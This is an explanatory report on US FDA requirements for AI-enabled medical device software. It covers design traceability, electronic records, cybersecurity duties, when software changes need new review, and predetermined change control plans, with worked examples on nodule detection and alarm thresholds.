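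In the guidance's example of risk tracing, a hazard (HAZ-XXX) leads to a software requirement (SRS-XXX), then to a design specification (SDS-XXX), and then to unit, integration and system tests. Each test has its own identifier and a pass or fail result. If one hazard leads to many requirements, the manufacturer can put the links in a separate document. Requirements may take the form of user stories or screen mockups, so agile teams need not rewrite them in a formal style.

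The FDA warns that design records written long after the work "could raise concerns" about whether the developer controls its design process. It wants the version history to begin when the software first became subject to design controls. Each entry has a date, a version number and a short account of what changed since the previous tested version. If the released version differs from the last one tested, the firm describes the difference and assesses its effect on safety. An AI team that fine-tunes its model after the final test would have to do the same.

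When a change could have unintended effects, the FDA also recommends regression testing, in which the team reruns tests the software passed before and compares the results. This is especially important after retraining, which can alter a model's output for patients the team wasn't thinking about.

The guidance also covers AI directly. Manufacturers should describe the methods and models they used, the populations the data came from, and how, when and where they collected the data. They should also describe the steps they took to find and address bias, and how they tell users about the model's limits. Final guidance therefore already covers the basic origin of training data, though most of the detail is still in draft guidance.

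### Electronic quality records and Part 11

A manufacturer can trace every hazard to a passing test and still leave an investigator unsure whether someone filled in the table after the fact. Part 11, in force since 1997, addresses this doubt. It applies to electronic records that other FDA regulations require. For example, it covers a signed approval of a design change but normally not a programmer's private notes on a failed experiment.

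When a firm controls access to a system, Part 11 requires it to validate the system, limit who can use it, and be able to give FDA inspectors accurate copies of the records. It also requires "secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails" of every entry or action that creates, modifies or deletes a record. New entries may not hide old ones, and the firm must keep the trail for at least as long as the record. An electronic signature must show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and the signature's meaning, such as review or approval. The system must link the signature to its record so that nobody can move it to another document.

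The FDA enforces Part 11 less strictly than its text requires. In a 2003 guidance on the regulation's scope, the agency said it would interpret Part 11 narrowly and exercise enforcement discretion over several requirements, including those for audit trails and validation. It suggested that firms use a documented risk assessment to decide how much of an audit trail they need. Some companies have taken this to mean that audit trails are optional.

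That conclusion is unsafe for device makers, because the FDA did not relax the regulations that require the records. Clause 4.2.5 of ISO 13485, now binding through the QMSR, requires that changes to a record remain identifiable and that manufacturers have procedures for the security and integrity of records. A shared spreadsheet that anyone can overwrite would be unlikely to meet that clause, whatever the FDA does about Part 11.

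Most programmers use Git, a version-control tool that records each change with its author, time and exact difference from the previous version. By default, however, the author's name and the time come from the user's own computer, and a user with enough access can rewrite the history. A firm that wants to rely on Git should block such rewriting, require individual logins and keep the server's logs. The evidence also includes trained models and datasets, which many teams keep in cloud folders where saving a new file under an old name can destroy the old one.

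ISO 13485 separately requires a firm to validate the software it uses to run its quality system before first use, in proportion to the risk. This covers the tool that stores the trace links. If an update to that tool dropped the links between tests and requirements without warning, the records would be wrong even though nobody had edited them.

Clause 4.2.5 also requires manufacturers to keep records for at least the lifetime of the device, as the manufacturer defines it, and no less than two years from release. This can conflict with the contracts under which hospitals supply patient data. If a contract requires the firm to delete the scans once training ends, the firm may be unable to repeat a disputed test three years later. The firm should negotiate to keep at least the test set, or keep a description of the deleted data detailed enough to support the original result.

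### Device logs, component lists and section 524B

Congress added section 524B to the Act in December 2022. It applies to a "cyber device", meaning one that contains software, can connect to the internet and has features that could be vulnerable to attack. Anyone who seeks permission to sell such a device must:

- submit a plan to monitor and address security vulnerabilities after release;
- maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure, and provide updates and patches;
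- supply a software bill of materials, a list of the device's commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf software components.

Failure to comply with these duties is a prohibited act. The component list also provides traceability. When researchers find a flaw in a widely used image-processing library, the manufacturer can search its lists and learn within minutes which releases contain the library. The FDA's guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, recommends that the list be machine-readable and include each component's level of support and end-of-support date. The statute mentions software components but not data, so a complete bill of materials can omit the dataset used to develop the model.

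The FDA interprets "can connect to the internet" broadly. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, by lawyers and a regulatory specialist who advise device makers, reports that companies are surprised when the FDA asks detailed questions about products with only a single USB port. The FDA considers that such a port can be enough, because someone could use it to connect the device to the internet even if the manufacturer never intended this.

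The FDA's cybersecurity guidance, which the agency revised in June 2025 to explain Section 524B, recommends that devices detect and record security events in a form that can serve as forensic evidence, although the statute itself does not mention logs. The guidance also recommends that the manufacturer document where the device stores its log files and how it archives or overwrites them.

A security log may not help explain a medical error. It can record every login and software update without storing the scan that the model analyzed, the model version or the score it produced. No general FDA rule requires an AI-enabled device to keep this clinical record. A manufacturer could decide through its risk analysis that the record is needed, and usually should if the AI affects urgent care. The log then needs protection because it may contain patient data.

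Without such a log, complaints are harder to trace back to the design. Part 820 requires the firm to record any unique device identifier with each complaint that it investigates or must report to the FDA. Under its definition, a batch can consist of units with the same software version. If the firm uses identifiers carefully, it can work out which release a hospital was running, but not what that release showed the doctor.

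### What the January 2025 draft adds for AI

Reading an ordinary program's code can show why it behaves as it does. A model's behavior also depends on its training data, so two models built with identical code can give different answers. The FDA addressed this in a January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, marked "not for implementation at this time".

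The draft has not been finalized, according to the latest public information. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported on October 2 that finalizing it is among the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027, but this is not a deadline. The draft still matters to manufacturers because it is the fullest account of what FDA reviewers want to know about a model. Hogan Lovells has noticed a "dramatic increase" in questions about AI security since the draft appeared, including questions about how firms manage and control their data. This is one firm's impression of its own clients' submissions, but an increase is plausible.

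Besides monitoring after release, the draft covers four matters that belong in a trace.

Data provenance is where the data came from and what happened to them afterwards. The firm should be able to state the collection sites and dates, the equipment, the criteria for including or excluding patients, and the characteristics of the patients who remained. It should also be able to describe how the data were cleaned. If a team removes blurred scans before testing, its accuracy figure does not cover blurred scans.

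The labeling method is how people decided on the right answer for each case. The draft uses the terms "annotation" and "reference standard" instead, because "labeling" already has a legal meaning. Useful records include the number and qualifications of the annotators, their instructions and how they settled disagreements. The choice of method can change the result considerably. Suppose three radiologists look for nodules and only one sees a faint 6 mm spot. Under a majority rule, the spot is not a nodule, so a model that doesn't flag it is scored as correct. If a biopsy later finds cancer there, the same output would be a miss under a reference standard based on biopsies.

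Test data should be kept separate from the data used to develop a model, because good results on cases the model has already seen may not carry over to new ones. Developers use training data to set the model's parameters and tuning data to choose between versions, and should use test data for neither. Splitting a folder of scans at random isn't enough, since one patient's scans from March and June could end up in both the training and test sets. The draft favors test data from different clinical sites, which also guards against a model that has learned patterns specific to one hospital's scanner. Developers should also control access to the test set. A team that checks every new version against the same test set and keeps the best one is gradually tuning to it, even if it never trains on those scans.

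Machine-learning engineers often call the data they use for tuning the "validation set", but the FDA uses "validation" to mean showing that a finished device meets users' needs. If a submission reports "validation accuracy" without explaining the term, a reviewer could think that the firm tested on independent data when it did not.

The model version identifies the exact model that produced a result. A product's version number is often too coarse for this, because the manufacturer may change either the model or the rest of the application without changing the other. A precise record would name the model file, the code and training data that produced it, and any threshold applied to its output. These identifiers are also useful later for the traceability table in a predetermined change control plan.

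Security measures can help keep these records reliable. Hogan Lovells lists hashes on training data among the protections the FDA recommends. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file, and changing even one pixel of one scan gives a different fingerprint. The hashes are mainly meant to reveal tampering, such as an attacker planting false examples in the training set. A manufacturer that stores the hash of each dataset can also prove years later that the folder on its server is the one it used.

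### One hazard followed to the label

In this hypothetical example, a program marks possible nodules (small growths that may be early cancers) on chest scans for a radiologist to check. Its manufacturer has identified a missed nodule as a hazard. The table shows six records that trace this hazard. A complete file would also contain the design specification, the unit tests and a separate requirement that limits false marks.

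| Link | Record | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | HAZ-07 | The software misses a nodule at least 6 mm wide, the radiologist overlooks it too, and a cancer goes untreated |
| Requirement | SRS-112 | The software marks at least 90% of such nodules, even at the lower end of the 95% confidence interval |
| Model version | MODEL-3.2 | Model file and hash; threshold of 0.35; code revision; training set TRAIN-9 |
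| Dataset version | TEST-4 | 500 patients with one nodule each, from three hospitals that supplied no training data; majority decision of three radiologists |
| Test result | SYS-88 | MODEL-3.2 marked 470 of the 500 nodules in TEST-4, or 94% (interval 91.6% to 95.8%): pass |
| Label statement | LBL-15 | "In a test on 500 patients, the software marked 94% of nodules 6 mm or wider" |

The confidence interval is the range of true detection rates that fit the result reasonably well. Its lower end is above 90%, so the model meets the requirement. A reader can also trace the 94% on the label back to the harm that the firm was trying to prevent.

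Now suppose the test report leaves out the words "in TEST-4". The engineer who ran the test has left the company, and the server holds two test sets of 500 patients each. The older one, TEST-3, includes 120 patients whose scans are also in TRAIN-9. Nobody can tell which set the 470 correct marks came from.

The difference could decide whether the product passed. If the engineer used TEST-3, the model may have found all 120 nodules in the patients it had trained on. It would then have found 350 of the 380 nodules in new patients, or 92.1%. With fewer patients, the interval would run from about 88.9% to 94.4%, and its lower end would no longer meet the requirement.

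The manufacturer can still prove that it recognized the hazard, set a requirement and tested MODEL-3.2. It can no longer prove that the model met SRS-112 on patients it had not seen, so it has no evidence that it controlled the hazard. A reader of the label would also take "a test on 500 patients" to mean 500 new patients. If 120 were not new, the statement could be misleading and the device misbranded.

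If the firm has kept the model file and both datasets, it can run MODEL-3.2 on TEST-4 again. A pass would be good evidence about the model and would probably reassure the hospitals that use it. But the result would be dated today, and the QMSR required the firm to have that evidence before it released the product.

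## Which software changes need a new FDA review

The QMSR's rules on design changes apply to every change in a device's software, including hotfixes and tweaks, but only some changes also need a new marketing submission. One regulation sets the test for 510(k) devices and another for PMA devices. Under both, the manufacturer makes the first decision about whether a change needs a submission.

### The two legal tests

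For 510(k) devices, 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3) requires a new 510(k) for a "major change or modification in the intended use of the device" or a change "that could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device". The same test applies to a device authorized through a De Novo request, unless its type is exempt from 510(k). The firm must file at least 90 days before it plans to distribute the changed device, and it can't legally sell the new version until the FDA clears it.

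The word "could" makes the test depend on what a change might do, so a firm can't put off the decision until it sees whether patients are harmed. "Significantly" excludes trivial effects, though the regulation sets no numerical threshold. The test covers improvements as well as harms, so a change that might make a monitor much better at spotting deterioration also needs review.

For PMA devices, 21 CFR 814.39, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Premarket Approval of Medical Devices*, requires a supplement before "a change affecting the safety or effectiveness of the device". The word "significantly" is missing, so a small effect is enough. The type of supplement depends on the change, as the FDA's *PMA Supplements and Amendments* explains:

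- A significant software change normally needs a 180-day supplement, usually with new laboratory testing but no new clinical data.
- A minor software change can go through a real-time supplement, which the firm and the FDA review together in a meeting or similar forum.
- A significant change in design or performance that needs substantial clinical data calls for a panel-track supplement, and an outside advisory panel may review it.
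- A redesign that amounts to a new generation of the device may need a whole new PMA.

A firm may make certain safety improvements before the FDA approves the supplement, but only changes to labeling, quality controls and manufacturing qualify. The firm can therefore strengthen a warning in the manual right away but must wait for approval before releasing a safer algorithm.

If a change to a PMA device does not affect safety or effectiveness, the firm generally includes it in a periodic report, which is usually annual. Firms file no such routine report for 510(k) devices, so the FDA may learn of an unsubmitted change only when it inspects the firm or receives the next 510(k).

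The PMA regulation puts the burden of deciding whether a change needs a new review "primarily on the PMA holder". A 510(k) manufacturer also decides for itself, and the FDA can disagree later. If the manufacturer wrongly decided that a change didn't need a new clearance, it has been selling a device without the required clearance, which can lead to a warning letter. The FDA has amended both the PMA and 510(k) regulations to exempt changes that follow an authorized PCCP.

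### The 2017 guidance

The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) explains how to apply the 510(k) test to software. It is final, nonbinding guidance and does not cover PMA devices, which have their own guidance from 2008. A 2011 FDA draft on device changes caused such an uproar that Congress ordered the agency to withdraw it and start again, according to the National Law Review. When the 2017 guidance came out, Scott Gottlieb, then the FDA commissioner, said it did not change the review standard, according to Healthcare Dive.

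The guidance is still current, but its references to Part 820 are out of date. The FDA listed it as final on its website in June 2026, and the agency's 2024 guidance on PCCPs refers manufacturers to it. However, it cites section 820.30 for design changes, which clause 7.3.9 of ISO 13485 now covers. The FDA's *Medical Devices; Quality Management System Regulation; Technical Amendments* (2025) corrected similar references in the agency's regulations but did not update guidance documents.

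The manufacturer starts with the purpose of the change. If it wants to improve clinical outcomes significantly, reduce a known risk or respond to adverse events, it probably needs a new 510(k) whatever the other answers are. Otherwise it works through a flowchart:

- Question 1: does the change only strengthen cybersecurity? If it has no other effect on the software or device, the firm records its analysis and files nothing. It needs enough analysis and testing to know that there is no other effect.
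- Question 2: does the change only return the device to the specification of the most recently cleared version? If so, a new 510(k) is unlikely to be necessary. The FDA gives two similar examples of laboratory software that merged new records with old ones. In one, a programmer had made a coding error, and the fix needed no submission. In the other, the requirement itself was badly worded. The firm had to change the design specification, so it moved on to the next question.
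- Question 3a: does the change create or alter a risk of significant harm that the cleared device does not already control? Significant harm means death, permanent impairment, or an injury that needs professional treatment. The firm judges the harm as it would be before any controls. If it can't estimate how likely the harm is, it should go by severity alone.
- Question 3b: does the change add or alter a control that is necessary to prevent significant harm? The FDA's example is an infusion pump with one alarm for a blocked line. Splitting the alarm in two, for blockages upstream and downstream, needs a new 510(k). A redundant extra control usually doesn't, if the existing ones already work.
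- Question 4: could the change significantly affect clinical functionality, or performance specifications tied to the intended use? Suppose a laboratory analyzer gets faster. If it saves time by shortening the chemical reaction, its results could suffer and the firm should file. If it only moves samples into place more quickly, the firm probably need not.

If the answer to question 3a, 3b or 4 is "yes", the manufacturer likely needs a new 510(k). The FDA also wants manufacturers to look at changes in the software's structure, such as a new operating system or a rewrite, even when they aren't meant to alter what the device does.

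Testing comes after this assessment. Successful routine verification and validation can confirm a decision not to file, but if a result is unexpected, the team should go through the questions again. If the assessment found that a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, the firm has to file even if every test passes.

### The record a firm keeps when it does not file

The 2017 guidance says that when a manufacturer concludes that a change does not require a new 510(k), it should document its reasons and keep the record for future reference. This internal record is the only evidence of how the manufacturer made the decision, and an FDA investigator can ask to see it.

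The FDA does not prescribe a form and accepts that the amount of detail may vary. The law firm AGG points out, in AGG's *FDA Issues Guidance on Submitting 510(k)s for Changes to Existing Devices*, that a companion guidance on device changes in general makes recommendations about documenting these decisions. A page of ticked boxes would be weak evidence, since it gives the answers without the reasons. A useful record would include:

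- the old and new version numbers, and for an AI-enabled device the exact model files;
- what changed, and why the firm wanted to change it;
- an answer to each relevant question, with the reasoning and the entries in the risk file behind it;
- the cleared version used for comparison, with its 510(k) number;
- the test results, and who approved the decision and when.

The FDA wants each new release compared with the device described in the most recent 510(k), or in the De Novo request if there has been no 510(k) since. Engineers naturally compare a release with the one before it, but that would let a firm change a device completely in small steps without a new review.

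Suppose the FDA cleared a hospital monitor that gives 20 false alarms a day on a typical ward, and four updates raise the number to 22, 24, 26 and then 28. Each update adds at most 10% to the previous release's number, so the team might reasonably call each one minor. But the fourth release gives 40% more false alarms than the cleared monitor, and nurses may have started to ignore them. If the combined effect of the updates could be significant, the firm has to file for a new FDA review, even though the last update was no bigger than the others. To make this comparison, the firm needs to keep the cleared model in working order, along with the data used to test it.

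When a manufacturer plans to release several changes together, it assesses each one separately and then all of them as a group. If only one needs a 510(k), it can release the others immediately, provided they work independently of that change.

The next 510(k) should describe any unsubmitted change since the last clearance that the original submission would have covered, such as a reworded warning. If the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, the eCFR text of 21 CFR 807.87(g) also requires data showing that the manufacturer considered the consequences.

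### Six changes to a hospital monitor

The answers below are for the earlier monitor with an alarm threshold of 80, assuming that the FDA cleared it through a 510(k) and that it has no PCCP. These answers are likely, but the details of a real device could change any of them.

A security patch is the easiest case. The manufacturer replaces a networking library that has a known flaw, confirms that scores and alarms are unaffected, and records the change. If the new library's encryption delays alarms by several seconds, the patch affects more than security, and the manufacturer has to answer the remaining questions.

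Whether a bug fix needs a new FDA review depends on the cleared specification. Suppose the specification requires the software to ignore pulse readings from a detached sensor, but the code treats them as zero. Correcting the code restores the cleared design, so an internal record is probably enough. If the specification doesn't mention detached sensors, the firm has to write a new requirement and assess the risks. If the developers of an AI model chose the alarm threshold of 80 using scores that contained the error, correct scores may trigger the alarm for different patients. The firm should therefore repeat its performance test before it treats the fix as a simple correction.

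Moving to a new operating system may or may not require a new 510(k). The FDA warns that an upgrade can have unintended effects on device drivers and other code. If the monitor gives the same scores, sounds its alarms within the specified time and needs only small changes to its test scripts, the firm can probably document the change without filing. Extensive rewriting of the scripts would suggest that the firm may need to file. If the move also shifts the software from the bedside to a shared hospital server, a network failure could silence the alarm. The firm needs a new 510(k) for this new cause of serious harm unless the cleared device already controls it.

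Lowering the alarm threshold from 80 to 70 very probably needs a new FDA review. The manufacturer is responding to complaints about late alarms, so it intends the change to make patients safer. The change also alters a risk control and affects how many deteriorating patients the monitor catches. The FDA gives the example of a surgical robot that stops when its position sensors disagree. Allowing the instrument to move further before it stops calls for a new 510(k), and lowering the alarm threshold is similar because it also changes a limit. Calculating the robot's movement more accurately, within the original limit, does not count as changing a necessary risk control, though the firm still has to consider clinical performance.

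None of the guidance's examples involves retraining a model on data from new hospitals. The closest is an improved algorithm for detecting dangerous heart rhythms in intensive care, which needs a new 510(k) because the change affects how many real events the algorithm catches and how many false alarms it raises. Retraining the monitor to work better at more hospitals has the same aim, so the manufacturer should expect to file. If it argues instead that the new hospitals resemble the old ones and that it only wants to maintain performance, it would have to explain why retraining could not have had a significant effect, which is hard to do convincingly. If the new data come from children and the manufacturer wants to start selling the monitor for them, it also has to assess the change in indications.

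The last change is a rewrite in another programming language that gives identical outputs. Moving from C to the closely related C++ may require little new code, and an internal record could be enough. A substantial rewrite likely needs a new 510(k). The FDA adds that a complete rewrite of a core algorithm, such as the alarm algorithm on a monitor, may need one even if the performance claims and risks stay the same, because it could affect performance indirectly. Testing can also show identical outputs only for the inputs tested. The new program might round numbers differently in rare cases, or run out of memory after three weeks of continuous use. The same questions apply if an AI tool did the rewriting.

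### Whether the test suits AI

The FDA's questions work best when engineers can say which part of a program changed and what depends on it. The guidance notes that unintended effects are less likely with a planned, modular design than with loosely structured code. A neural network is an extreme case of loose structure, because retraining can adjust parameters throughout the model and any output may change. For example, the nodule detector's old and new versions might each find 470 of the 500 nodules in a test but miss different ones. If the two sets of 30 misses didn't overlap, 60 patients would get a different result while the detection rate stayed at 94%.

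Read literally, "could significantly affect" would cover almost any retraining, so a firm that updates often could have its next version ready before the FDA had cleared the last one. A firm that retrains every quarter has a new version about every 91 days, while the median time to clear an AI-enabled device in 2025 was 142 days, though review of an update may be quicker. Under a looser reading, two conscientious manufacturers could reach opposite decisions about the same update.

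The Congressional Research Service reports disagreement about whether the law needs to change. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the FDA identify the new powers it needs to oversee AI devices. Others consider the current law flexible enough because, for example, it lets the FDA exempt types of class II devices from the 510(k) requirement.

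One reply to the criticism is that performance testing is enough, whatever changed inside the model, because only the model's outputs affect patients. A manufacturer can run the old and new models on the same independent cases and count every difference, including the 60 patients above. The FDA suggests judging many software risks by severity alone because ordinary statistics can't give the probability of a software failure. AI has an advantage here because those statistics can estimate how often a model misses a case, such as 30 in 500, with a confidence interval.

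This reply is persuasive for what the test measures, but the overall result can hide a serious problem. Suppose 20 of the 500 test patients have scarred lungs. The old model found nodules in 18 of them and the retrained model finds nodules in 12, with no change for anyone else. The total detected falls from 470 to 464, or 92.8%, and the lower end of the confidence interval is about 90.2%, so the new model still meets the requirement of at least 90%. A team that looked only at the total would release it, even though its detection rate in patients with scarred lungs has dropped from 90% to 60%.

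Testing by subgroup would catch this drop only if someone had thought to check patients with scarred lungs and the test set contained enough of them. Even if the software passes, the firm is still legally required to file when the change could have had a significant effect. Performance testing is most convincing when the firm has chosen the patient groups, measures and pass marks before it retrains, and the FDA has already agreed to them, which the firm can arrange through a PCCP.

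## Predetermined change control plans

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets a manufacturer get the FDA's agreement to future changes when it submits the device. The plan lists each change, the method for making it and the test it has to pass. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can release a listed change without another submission, as long as it follows the plan. A manufacturer that retrains its model every quarter can then avoid waiting months for the FDA to clear each new version.

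Predetermined change control plans are optional. Kathryn Drzewiecki, who leads digital health policy at the FDA's device center, said they can reduce how many supplemental applications a firm has to file, according to RAPS's *Experts*.

### From the 2019 paper to the current guidance

The FDA introduced predetermined change control plans in a 2019 discussion paper and asked for public feedback. Congress gave the plans a legal basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under that section, a manufacturer does not need a PMA supplement or a new 510(k) for a change that is consistent with a plan the FDA has approved or cleared. The FDA may require labeling that keeps the device safe to use as it changes, performance standards for the changes, and notification if the device does not work as the plan intended.

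Section 515C covers all kinds of devices. The FDA's detailed advice for AI-enabled devices is in nonbinding guidance that it finalized in December 2024 and reissued on August 18, 2025. The final version stayed close to the 2023 draft. In *Small Change*, Baumhardt (2025) considers the guidance's new title the most noteworthy difference, because it covers AI in general instead of machine learning alone. The FDA also added a section on version control (RAPS, 2024).

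The August 2025 reissue seems to have changed very little. The FDA Group (2025), in *RA/QA News Roll*, reports that the agency removed references to Biden-era AI policy, such as the December 2024 text's statement that it was consistent with the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The three-part plan, the decision flowchart and the six example scenarios remain, so most advice written about the 2024 version still applies. *AEGIS*, a 2026 paper on monitoring medical AI, calls the August guidance a landmark, but its substance dates from December 2024.

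Both versions predate the QMSR. The August text mentions the coming regulation but still tells firms to follow the Quality System Regulation. Manufacturers now have to apply such passages to the QMSR. For example, the 2024 text tells firms to document minor changes in the "device master record", whose closest successor is the medical device file.

FDA's *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024), a separate draft guidance, would cover plans for every kind of device, with or without AI. It was published in August 2024 and was still a draft in August 2026, according to the latest public information. King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* notes that some process changes in the AI guidance appear to match this draft. Makers of medical software without AI can already use section 515C, but there is no final guidance written for their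 products.

### What a plan contains

A plan has three parts: a description of modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment.

The description of modifications lists the changes the firm wants to make. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) summarizes the FDA's standard as changes that are specific, limited and verifiable. "Improve the model as new data become available" would be too vague. A better entry would specify that the firm may retrain the model up to four times a year on scans from additional hospitals, to raise its detection rate without changing its inputs. Only changes that would otherwise need a new submission belong on the list, since the firm can make smaller ones under its quality system.

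The modification protocol explains how the firm will develop, test and release each change. It has four components:

- Data management covers how the firm will collect representative data, decide on the right answer for each case and reduce bias. The test data should come from several sites and stay sequestered, meaning out of the developers' reach.
- Retraining covers which parts of the model may change, what triggers a new round of training, and how the firm will avoid overfitting, in which a model fits its training cases so closely that it does worse on new ones.
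- Performance evaluation sets out the study design, the measures, the statistical methods and the pass marks. It also includes checks that nothing else about the device has become worse.
- Update procedures cover installation, cybersecurity testing, revised labeling and notices to users. They also explain how the firm will monitor the new version and when it will go back to the old one.

In the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias, and explains how the protocol controls those risks. The manufacturer also has to assess the changes in combination. For example, it might retrain its model and later add support for a new scanner. Each change could pass its own test without anyone having tested the retrained model on scans from the new scanner.

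The FDA recommends a traceability table that matches each planned change to the methods for carrying it out. The example below is for an invented program that looks for bleeding on head scans and alerts a radiologist. Sensitivity is the share of scans with bleeding that the program flags, and specificity is the share of scans without bleeding that it does not flag.

| Planned change | Data management | Retraining | Performance evaluation | Updates |
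|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1: retrain to improve sensitivity or specificity | DM-1: scans from at least five hospitals; sequestered test set | RT-1: parameters may change; inputs and model design may not | PE-1: lower 95% bounds above 88% sensitivity and 90% specificity | UP-1: same version for all hospitals; release note; rollback limits |
| M2: accept scans from more scanner models | DM-2: test scans from each new scanner | RT-2: none | PE-2: the PE-1 pass marks, met separately on each new scanner | UP-2: add the scanner to the manual |

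The codes let a reader trace a released change to the exact method the FDA agreed to. An empty cell would also be easy to spot, and would mean the firm had asked permission for a change without saying how it would do part of the work.

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If the agency and the firm can't resolve problems with the plan, the FDA may authorize the device once the firm withdraws the plan, according to The FDA Group. Trying to resolve these problems can take time. The FDA encourages firms to discuss a plan before they submit it, particularly for high-risk, life-sustaining or implantable devices.

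### When a change fits the plan

After authorization, the firm takes each proposed change through a short decision path:

1. Is the change listed in the description of modifications?
2. Did the firm make and test it exactly as the protocol requires, and did it meet every pass mark?
3. If both answers are yes, the firm records the change in its quality system and releases it without a new submission.
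4. If either answer is no, the firm applies the ordinary test for changes. In most cases it will have to file.

A plan can't take a device beyond its intended use, and changes should generally stay within its indications, the diseases and patients it is meant for. In the FDA's examples, the maker of patient-monitoring software could use a plan to retrain its model to reduce false alarms, but would need a new submission to claim that the software predicts something new. A plan for skin-lesion software could cover extending it to other smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum specification, but not adding thermal imaging or offering the software to patients when the FDA had authorized it for doctors.

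For the hospital monitor discussed earlier, lowering the alarm threshold and retraining on data from new hospitals are both good candidates for a plan, since neither changes the monitor's purpose. Selling it for use in children would be much harder to include if the FDA had cleared it only for adults.

### Automatic and local updates

The FDA accepts plans for both manual updates and automatic ones, in which software changes the model without a person's review. An update can be global, with every customer getting the same version, or local, with a version adapted to one hospital or even one patient. The firm has to state in the description of modifications which kinds of update it intends to make.

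A plan could in principle cover a model that keeps learning in use, but *AEGIS* reports that marketed AI devices are generally locked after authorization. One likely reason is that when updates are automatic, no engineer has a chance to examine a strange result and stop the release. The software would have to run the tests, apply the acceptance criteria and restore the old version if something went wrong, and the firm would have to validate all of that beforehand.

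Local updates also have too little test data. Suppose one hospital has only 40 scans with bleeding, and its local version flags 37 of them, or 92.5%. The lower 95% confidence bound is below 85%, so the version misses the 88% pass mark. With ten times as many scans and nearly the same detection rate, it would pass. A firm that wants local versions needs either a way to combine evidence across hospitals or hospitals with enough cases.

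### Versions, labels and predicates

A firm with a plan has to maintain version histories for both the device and the plan. Each release record should therefore identify the model file and the plan version that applied. Most revisions to the plan need a new marketing submission, so a firm that wants to lower a pass mark from 90% to 88% can't simply edit its protocol. Brown and Szewczyk point out that the firm also needs a new unique device identifier when an update creates a new version or model.

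The FDA may require firms to tell users in the labeling that the device contains machine learning and has an authorized PCCP. As the firm makes changes, it should update the labeling to explain what changed, what evidence supports the change and how the change affects the device's inputs and outputs. Release notes and a version history are common ways to do this. The FDA's public summary of each device should also describe the plan in general terms.

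Under Section 515C, when a manufacturer claims that a new device is substantially equivalent to one with a PCCP, the FDA compares the new device with the version it originally authorized, before any changes under the plan. If a device detected 90% of bleeds when it was authorized and 95% after three planned updates, the FDA would compare a competitor's device with the 90% version. The updated version can become a predicate only after the FDA has cleared it separately. A manufacturer that wants to build its next product on an improved version may therefore choose to file a 510(k) for that version, even though the plan makes one unnecessary.

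### Why a deviation can make a device illegal to sell

An authorized plan lets the firm make a change without a new filing only if the change is consistent with the plan. Suppose the maker of the head-scan program retrains its model and tests it on scans from three hospitals, although the protocol requires five. Even if the model performs well and is safe, the change doesn't follow the plan, so the firm must use the ordinary criteria to decide whether to file. Under those criteria, a retrained model will usually need a new 510(k).

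If the firm releases the new version anyway, it may be selling a device without the clearance it needs. The device can be misbranded because the firm didn't notify the FDA. It can also be adulterated because the law treats a new device without clearance or another authorization as class III, which requires premarket approval. Skipping tests or records that the firm's quality system requires is a separate ground for adulteration.

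The FDA is strict about this because it agreed to the change based on the method, without seeing the finished model. A firm that used a different method would be releasing something the agency had never assessed. A firm therefore needs a protocol it can follow for years. If the protocol names five particular hospitals as sources of scans, the firm can no longer follow it once one of them stops supplying data. Wording such as "at least five hospitals" would let the firm replace one or add a sixth.

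### A retrained model that fails its test

The head-scan program's maker now retrains its model under M1, following every step of the protocol. It tests the retrained model on 1,600 sequestered scans, 400 with bleeding and 1,200 without.

| | Correct results | Rate | Lower 95% bound | Pass mark | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 372 of 400 | 93.0% | 90.5% | Above 88% | Pass |
| Specificity | 1,092 of 1,200 | 91.0% | 89.4% | Above 90% | Fail |

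The model's measured specificity of 91% was not enough to pass, because the pass mark applies to the lower bound. With 1,200 scans, a measured rate of 91% is compatible with a true rate as low as about 89.4%. The model needed 1,099 correct negatives and fell seven short.

If a change fails the tests in the plan, the firm does not release it, and hospitals keep using the current version. The firm records the failure in its quality system, along with the model file, test set, plan version, results and the name of the person who made the decision. It has to keep the failed result on file even if a later attempt succeeds, because an investigator who sees only the success can't tell how many attempts came before it.

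Now suppose the current version had flagged 366 of the same 400 bleeds and cleared 1,104 of the 1,200 other scans. The retrained model finds six more bleeds but also raises 12 more false alarms, a trade some radiologists would gladly accept. Bleeding is much rarer in ordinary practice than in this test set, however. If one scan in 20 showed bleeding, the retrained model would raise about 13 extra false alarms for every extra bleed it found. The manufacturer may still think the trade worthwhile, but it has to justify it to the FDA in a new submission.

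The team also can't fix a failed result by adjusting the alert threshold until the model passes on the test scans, because that would turn the test set into tuning data. If the plan allows threshold changes, the team can choose a new threshold using its tuning data and should then test the model on scans it has not used before.

The formula for the bound can also decide whether the model passes. The figures above use the simplest approximation. The Wilson method, which is more reliable for small samples and rates near 100%, gives 90.1% and 89.2%, so the model fails with both methods. If the model had cleared 1,100 negatives, the simple formula would have given 90.1%, a pass, and the Wilson method 89.97%, a fail. The protocol has to name the method in advance so that the team can't choose one after seeing the data.

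### How many devices have plans

Few manufacturers use predetermined change control plans. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) found 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorized from 2023 through 2025, and only 43 of them (5.4%) had an authorized plan. The first plan dated from the third quarter of 2023. These findings are from their research letter, *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, as reported by Eglovitch (2026) in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*.

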